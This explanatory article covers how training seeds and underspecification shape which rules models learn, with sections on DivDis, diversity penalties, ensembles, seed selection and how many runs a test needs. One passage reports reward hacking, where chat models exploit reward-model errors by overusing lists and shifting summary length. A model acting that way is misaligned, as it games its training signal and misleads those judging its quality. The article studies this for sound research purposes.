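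Examples that distinguish the two rules are also just as effective at teaching the wrong one. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), a transformer trained on 100,000 questions that fit both rules and 10,000 that fit only the linear rule scored 0% on the hierarchical rule. Less direct evidence, such as the center-embedded sentences that Qin and colleagues varied, changes how likely a model is to learn each rule, but models with different seeds can still learn different rules when the mixture is intermediate.

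### Training models to disagree

A developer who can't name the competing rules can make the training method search for them. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose a method called DivDis. It uses labelled training data and a set of unlabelled examples from the setting where the model will work. One network has several output layers, or heads, and each head gives its own answer. The loss is

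sum over i of L(fᵢ) + λ₁ · sum over pairs of I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ · sum over i of KL(p(ŷᵢ), p(y))

L(fᵢ) is head i's ordinary loss on the labelled data. I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data, which measures how much knowing one head's answer helps predict the other's. The last term keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix p(y), so that no head gives every unlabelled example the same label. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two added terms.

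Rewarding heads only for disagreeing wouldn't work, because one head could reverse another's answers while using the same feature. Suppose the four combinations of link and sender are equally common among unlabelled emails.

| What head 1 uses | What head 2 uses | Disagreement | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Link | 0% | 1 bit |
| Link | Link, with answers reversed | 100% | 1 bit |
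| Link | Sender | 50% | 0 bits |

The heads' predictions have zero mutual information only if the heads use different features. After training, DivDis finds the unlabelled examples on which the heads differ most, has a person label a few of them, and keeps the head that predicts the most of those labels correctly.

Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. In the training set, every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land, so a model could get every label right by classifying the background. The team measured accuracy on the group each method classified least accurately, such as waterbirds on land. DivDis reached 82.4% with two heads and 16 labels. Two independently trained models reached 34.8% when combined, and only 36.0% when the team used the labels to choose between them, because both had learned the background.

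On the images Shah and colleagues used to demonstrate simplicity bias, each of which joins a digit to a photograph, DivDis scored over 75%, while standard training did no better than guessing. DivDis was less successful on celebrity photographs, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, against 81.1% for the best competing method. However, that method's accuracy fell to 40.6% when it was tuned without information about the groups.

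Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train a set of models without unlabelled data. They add a penalty for each pair of models at each training example h:

λ · ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h)

Here ∇g(h) is the gradient of a model's top score with respect to its input, which shows how strongly each part of the input affects the answer. For a spam filter, this gradient is the pair of weights. The dot product is 0.5 for two filters at (0.5, 0.5) and 0 for filters at (1, 0) and (0, 1). But filters at (2, −1) and (−1, 2) also fit the training emails, and their dot product is −4. A strong penalty can therefore favour strange rules over sensible ones.

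The main test used pictures made of four blocks, any one of which was enough to predict the label. The table gives the accuracy of the best of 32 models on tests where only one block was informative. The last column is for models trained with only that block informative.

| Informative block | Different seeds only | With the penalty | Trained on that block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 95.6% | 99.7% |
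| House number | 50.0% | 81.8% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 69.2% | 77.4% |
| Photograph | 50.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

Teney and colleagues repeated the experiment five times, and every model trained without the penalty relied on the digit alone. Training with more seeds would probably never have produced a model that used the other rules. The penalty helped only modestly on more natural pictures in four artistic styles, where the best of 64 models averaged 84.2% with it and 82.9% without it. Both figures are biased upward because the team used the test results to pick the best model.

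Lee and colleagues report only 33.4% on the bird photographs for their version of this method, but they used two models, and the method seems to work better with more.

Both methods still need outside information to choose a model, since ordinary training examples can't show which rule the developer intended. DivDis also needs unlabelled data from situations where the rules differ, so it works well for a known new setting, such as a hospital with scans but no diagnoses, but poorly for requests nobody has anticipated.

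### Combining several runs

An ensemble combines the answers of several models. If each model's error on an input is a part b that all runs share plus an independent part with variance σ², the average of k models has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/k

Averaging the outputs of five runs cuts the variance between seeds to a fifth but leaves the error of the average prediction unchanged. For example, averaging many spam filters whose starting weights are symmetric about zero gives an output of about 0.5 for an email from a known sender that contains a suspicious link. Different ensembles of these filters agree closely, but they are all wrong if suspicious links are the true sign of spam.

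Models fine-tuned from one pretrained network also inherit the same errors from it, so an ensemble should work better if its members come from separate pretraining runs. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by using ensembles of five reward models to pick the best of several candidate summaries. They then used a larger reward model to estimate how often the pick was better than a summary from the starting model.

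| Reward model used for picking | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five models from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from separate pretraining runs | 90% |

The pretraining seed also changed the sample of text, so part of the last gain may come from more varied data. The judge had trained on the same human preferences as the smaller models and might share their errors, but a language model that hadn't seen those preferences also favoured ensembles over single models. On a second task, giving helpful answers, its ratings showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble.

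Ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting the reward model's errors, but did not eliminate it. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of the chat model's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. All the members of the ensemble rewarded these patterns, so their average did too. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the answers so far from the preference data that all the reward models make the same mistake. Low disagreement within an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that its score is right.

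Averaging the weights of several models produces a single model, which takes less compute to run than all of them. *UMM-RM* (2025), in its review of earlier work, says this approach makes reward models more reliable on unfamiliar data. It works only if the models are compatible. For most of the networks Frankle and colleagues tested, averaging the weights of two copies trained separately from the start produced a model that did no better than guessing.

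Another version averages the weights from several points within one run. *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2021) tested this with ten seeds of a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy improved for seven of the ten, but the runs still made different mistakes. With one unusually poor seed excluded, their agreement on errors rose only from 0.388 to 0.411 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is to be expected, because averaging within a run can't cancel a tendency that the run has had throughout.

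### Picking the best seed

Choosing the seed with the best score on familiar data gains almost nothing when training is stable, as Jordan found with lucky seeds on CIFAR-10. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (Hoque and Hossain, 2026) gives another example, using a vision-language model that decides which of three statements a picture supports. The competition entry with the best test score out of ten got 3.5% of the questions wrong, while three new runs of the same recipe had an average error rate of 4.07%.

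No majority vote of three or four models beat the best single model, although the comparison favours that model because it was chosen for its test score. This is likely because the runs shared many errors. Nine runs, with three seeds at each of three training-set sizes, all missed the same 18 questions, while a typical run missed about 40.

Seed selection can work for a behaviour that really differs between runs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* compared ten networks for recognising handwritten digits and ten for detecting frost in pictures of Mars. For each network, the researchers counted the proofs of robustness to changes of several sizes on 100 test pictures. They then correlated the counts for the first 50 pictures with those for the other 50.

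For digits, the correlation was at least 96.6% at all three sizes of change. For Mars frost, it ranged from 31.1% to 83.4% across six sizes of change. The study concludes that a seed that performs well by luck may not do so on new data, and warns against selecting one.

Test noise may explain much of the contrast between the Mars and digit results. Where the Mars correlation was lowest, the networks' scores had a standard deviation of 5.9 points, and independent differences on 100 pictures could produce a standard deviation of up to 4.9 points. For digits, the standard deviation was 20 to 29 points, far more than such noise could produce. In addition, with only ten networks, a correlation of 31% has a 95% interval from about −40% to 79%. The Mars results are therefore weak evidence that real differences in robustness fail to carry over.

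A developer who picks the best-scoring seed should test that model again on new examples, because its first score is probably partly luck. The selection test should also match the intended use, because in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments a model's results on one stress test were usually only weakly related to its results on another.

### How many runs a test needs

If a behaviour appears in a share p of runs, the chance that at least one of n independent runs shows it is

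1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each training run has a 10% chance of producing a behaviour, a set of 22 runs has about a 90% chance of containing at least one case.

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in 5 runs | Runs needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 4 |
| 10% | 41% | 22 |
| 5% | 23% | 45 |
| 1% | 5% | 230 |

If none of n runs shows the behaviour, the 95% upper limit on p, the probability that a run shows it, is the value that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, this is about 3/n, so after 100 clean runs the behaviour could still occur in about 3% of runs. For small n, 3/n is too high. With five clean runs it gives 60%, while the exact limit is 45%, which still rules out very little.

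These figures assume that the test detects the behaviour whenever a run has it, and that the runs are independent. Twenty-two copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model aren't independent, and if pretraining determines the behaviour, they amount to a single run. For comparing training methods in such cases, Sellam and colleagues propose the Multi-Bootstrap, which estimates the combined uncertainty due to the choice of pretraining seeds, fine-tuning seeds and test questions.

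### Testing a method or a model

Testing a claim about a training method takes many runs, because the claim is about the results the method tends to produce. In Hoque and Hossain's first comparison, which used one seed, more data seemed to help. Errors fell from 4.9% to 3.5% when they increased the training set from 2,000 to 2,600 examples. With three new seeds, errors averaged 3.97% for the smaller set and 4.07% for the larger one. Statistical tests on a single pair of models can't detect this mistake, because they account for variation between test questions but not between training runs.

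A company about to release a model needs to know how often one fixed set of weights fails, which it can test with many varied inputs rather than 22 pretraining runs. By the same arithmetic, if the model handles 3,000 randomly chosen requests without a failure, its failure rate on requests of that kind is probably below 0.1%. This limit doesn't cover unfamiliar requests or users who deliberately search for weak points.

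Extra runs can still help with this test by identifying inputs to check. If copies disagree on an input, the training data probably didn't determine the answer. DivDis uses disagreement in the same way to choose which examples to label. But comparing copies won't reveal any shortcut that they all share.

Safety results for one training run are also a poor substitute for testing another. Chang and colleagues found that models from separate pretraining runs on the same data differed considerably in which requests they refused. A developer who retrains a model therefore has to test the new one. The developer also has to test again after further fine-tuning, since even harmless examples can weaken refusals.
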